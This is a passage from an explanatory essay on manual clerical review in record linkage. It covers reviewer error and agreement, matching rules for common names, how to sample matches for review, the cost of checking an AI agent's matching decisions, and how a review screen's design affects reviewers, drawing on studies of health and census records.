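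Reviewers can also agree because they follow the same flawed rule. Sorsavanh, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, asked three people to find duplicates among 20,433 health records of children in Laos. Working alone, they found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matching records. After discussing their differences, they settled on 3,191, fewer than any of them had found individually.

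Many newborns in the Lao records had no permanent name yet, and about 500 had the placeholder "Eanoi", meaning "baby". The reviewers' written rules therefore counted two records as one child if the date of birth, sex, village and both parents' names agreed, even when the child's name differed. Three reviewers who all followed this rule correctly would all count twin sisters as one child. Sorsavanh and colleagues acknowledge that their matching methods could not separate twins.

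When one reviewer answers "match" and another answers "no match", one of them must be wrong, so the reviewers' average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets* reports that pairs of reviewers disagreed on between 1.8% and 13.6% of cases in four sets of American health records. The highest rate came from a comparison with federal death records, which were nearly complete but had fewer fields to compare. It implies an average error rate of at least 6.8%. One reviewer of those records disagreed with colleagues on 59% of pairs, possibly from pressing the wrong button, a problem that might have gone unnoticed with only one reviewer.

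### A stricter rule for common names

A reviewer can partly make up for limited information by requiring more agreement when a name is common. Coeli, Saraceni and colleagues (2021), in *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, gave eight reviewers in Rio de Janeiro three simple rules for linking welfare, health and death records:

- If the name is rare, accept the match even if one or more other details disagree.
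- If the name is common, accept the match only if every other detail agrees.
- Otherwise, accept the match if the date of birth agrees and either the mother's name or the address does too.

A name counted as common if it had only one surname and was frequent in Brazil. This rule follows the same principle as Newcombe's weights for rare and common birthplaces, but a reviewer can apply it without calculation. A reviewer matching companies might accept a distinctive name despite an outdated address, but require the street and sector to agree for a less distinctive name like Halden Foods.

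The reviewers in Coeli and colleagues' study had three hours of training and had to classify at least 90% of 200 test pairs correctly before they started. Between 0.40% and 3.89% of the matches they accepted were false, depending on which records they were linking. Coeli and colleagues warn that the true rates may be higher, because the people who checked a sample of the decisions knew what the first reviewer had decided. The study shows that reviewers could work accurately with the rules they were given, but it doesn't show how much the rules helped, because it didn't compare them with any others.

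### Which matches to review

Under Fellegi and Sunter's procedure, clerks review only pairs that score between the two thresholds. This saves them time, but they never see a false match that scores above the upper threshold, such as a namesake at 0.99. Reviewing only the cases on which two systems disagree similarly misses the errors on which they agree. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the accepted matches as well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C4* lists manual review of automatic links as one way to evaluate their accuracy.

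Reviewers can concentrate their sample on the scores where errors are most common. In a trial on 2011 census data, Shipsey and Edwards found seven false matches among 15,824 accepted pairs with low scores, but only one among about 205,000 with high scores. They planned to sample the low scores more heavily and to skip pairs that both the rules and the score clearly supported. To check whether skipping was safe, they reviewed 500 such pairs that were missing from an earlier list of known matches and found no false matches.

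An agent's developer can't assume that high scores are this reliable, since a language model gave nearly perfect scores to wrong matches in Han and colleagues' tests. Low scores can mislead too, so Boyd and colleagues sampled 100 pairs from each of 31 score bands, including bands below the cutoff for accepting a match. The low bands are needed to estimate how many true matches the software rejected.

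Lam, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, also take into account how many plausible candidates a record has. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the candidates' probabilities, assuming that one of them is right, the effective number of candidates is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two equally likely companies called Halden Foods give a value of 2. If one has a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02, the value is 1.1, because there is little doubt about which is right. The design groups pairs by score, pattern of agreement, gender and ambiguity, then selects a larger share of the ambiguous ones for review. It would still select only a small share of pairs in which the search had missed the right company and left a wrong one with no apparent rival.

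Lam and colleagues tested the design on 478,307 pairs of historical records with known answers. With 22.9% of the pairs reviewed, its estimate of the share that were true matches was off by 4.2 percentage points. With only 7.2% reviewed, it was off by 9.3 points. Errors were largest for pairs with middling and fairly low scores, reaching 23 points in one band in the smaller review, and were almost zero in the highest band.

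Errors of 4.2 and 9.3 points are surprisingly large for so much reviewing. A simple random sample of 7.2% of the pairs would usually come within about half a point of the true share. The error on the larger budget was nearly the same in all five repetitions, with an average of 4.24 points and a maximum of 4.28, which suggests bias rather than chance. But the design did keep ambiguous records well represented on the smaller budget, so a developer could use it to find difficult cases and take a separate random sample to measure how often the agent is wrong.

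Choosing the right pairs may matter less than showing reviewers the right details. In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues made several samples of difficult pairs, each with 100 true matches and 100 non-matches, and judged them without knowing the answers. They varied the range of agreement patterns in the samples and the details reviewers could see, and found that the details mattered more. The reviewers also seemed to rely on a mental picture of what a match looks like. This could be a problem with namesakes, because a namesake's record with a plausible address fits that picture well.

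### The cost of reviewing an agent

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 matching decisions a day and refers 3% of them to a person. At two minutes each, the 300 referred cases take ten hours.

Two minutes per case is a reasonable average, but the time depends on the task. Shipsey and Edwards report that before the census, researchers watched five clerks work for a full day. The fastest clerk, who compared records directly, decided about 54 cases an hour, while clerks who had to pick from a list of candidates decided about 18. At those speeds, 300 cases would take between 5.6 and 17 hours. A second person reviewing every case would double the time, but if only 30 of the 300 involved a payment or a deletion, reviewing those again at two minutes each would add one hour.

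None of this work covers the 9,700 decisions that the agent didn't refer. If 1% of them are wrong, 97 errors get through each day. Reviewing a random 100 of the 9,700 each day takes another three hours and 20 minutes and finds about one error. After 30 days, the reviewers would have checked 3,000 decisions and found about 30 errors, which would put the true error rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. This gives the developer an estimate of the error rate but corrects only about one of the 97 daily errors. To prevent more, the developer has to find their common causes, such as a search tool that returns only the first match.

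The developer can find more errors with the same effort by sampling risky cases more heavily. Suppose 700 of the 9,700 decisions involve common names and 10% of those are wrong, while only 0.3% of the other 9,000 are. A random sample of 100 finds one error on average, but a sample of 50 from each group finds about five. To estimate the total, the developer scales up each group separately, so five errors among 50 decisions about common names imply 70 among all 700. The developer still has to sample the other 9,000, because they may be wrong about which cases are risky.

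These calculations, like Lam and colleagues' simulation, assume that reviewers make no mistakes. When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer can distort the estimate. Suppose the reviewers of the 3,000 decisions catch 80% of the 30 false matches and wrongly reject 1% of the 2,970 correct ones. They flag 24 false matches and about 30 correct ones, so the error rate appears to be 1.8% instead of 1%.

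If c is the share of false matches that reviewers catch and a is the share of correct matches that they wrongly reject, then

true error rate = (reported error rate − a) / (c − a).

With the figures above, this gives 0.008 / 0.79, or about 1%. A developer could estimate c and a by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' work. Most of the studies described here report how many of the matches clerks accepted were false, which doesn't show what share of false matches they caught.

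### What to show the reviewer

The clerks in these studies matched records of people, mostly for research or official statistics. Reviewing an agent's choice is a similar task, but some of the lessons for agent review are inferences.

| Practice | Support |
|---|---|
| Give reviewers more details about each entity | Tested on records of people |
| Use two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | Tested on records of people |
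| Show the candidates that the agent rejected | Partly tested: lists of candidates helped census clerks find missed matches, but the effect on false matches is unknown |
| Show the user's original request | Inference |
| Hide which candidate the agent chose | Inference |
| Include cases with known answers | Tested for training reviewers; inference for measuring how many of an agent's false matches they catch |

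ONS found that repeated decisions improved its clerks' matching, but doesn't say by how much. A second reviewer can catch carelessness or an unusual interpretation. But several people can make the same mistake if they have the same poor information or follow the same bad rule, as happened in the studies of invented records and Lao children. For a high-stakes action, the second reviewer should look for new evidence, such as the registration number on the customer's invoice.

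Showing the rejected candidates lets a reviewer notice that another Halden Foods fits the request better. The list should also include results from a fresh search, since the agent may never have retrieved the right company. Reviewers also need the user's original request, because the agent may have reworded it. The annotators who accepted claims about the wrong company had seen the request, so the review form could ask separately which company the user meant and whether the agent's answer is true of that company.

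A reviewer who sees the agent's choice first may look only for reasons to approve it. Coeli and colleagues warned about checkers who knew the earlier decision, which supports this concern, but none of these studies compared reviewers who could see a decision with reviewers who couldn't. To hide the agent's choice, the software can list the candidates in random order, ask the reviewer to pick one, and send any disagreement with the agent to a second person. Hiding the choice is impractical when the reviewer has to approve a finished email or report that names the company, but someone else could check the company before reading the draft.

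Reviewers may also benefit from seeing the records already on file. Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review*, recommend this because an old address or telephone number can explain a mismatch. But if a wrong record is already on file, the next one from the same company could look right to reviewers, as it did to the language models in Han and colleagues' tests. The software could reduce this risk by showing where each detail came from.

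The design of the screen can also affect decisions. O'Dair, Edwards and Scott (2022), in *The Clerical Resolution Online Widget (CROW)*, describe software that shows one pair at a time and highlights the differences. They estimate that it cut the time spent on one project by 25%, and they believe it improved accuracy but give no figures for that. Highlighting caused problems in the trial that Shipsey and Edwards report. It marked addresses as different when only the commas differed, and it sometimes hid people's middle names. Some of the five clerks had also misunderstood the screen for matching households and didn't feel confident enough to ask for help.

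When the candidates are people, showing more of them exposes more personal information. In *Privacy-by-design*, Kum, Ragan and colleagues tested software that at first hides most details and shows only where two records differ. Reviewers click to reveal other details as needed. In two projects with 490 uncertain pairs, teams of four confirmed 316 matches while seeing about 30% of the identifying information. The study doesn't show how many of these decisions were correct, because the teams' agreed answers were the only standard.

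Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option. A census clerk could refer an unclear case to an expert, who might find the answer in an old address or an image of the form. If a customer's request fits two companies called Halden Foods equally well, no expert can settle it from the registry, so the reviewer has to ask the customer.
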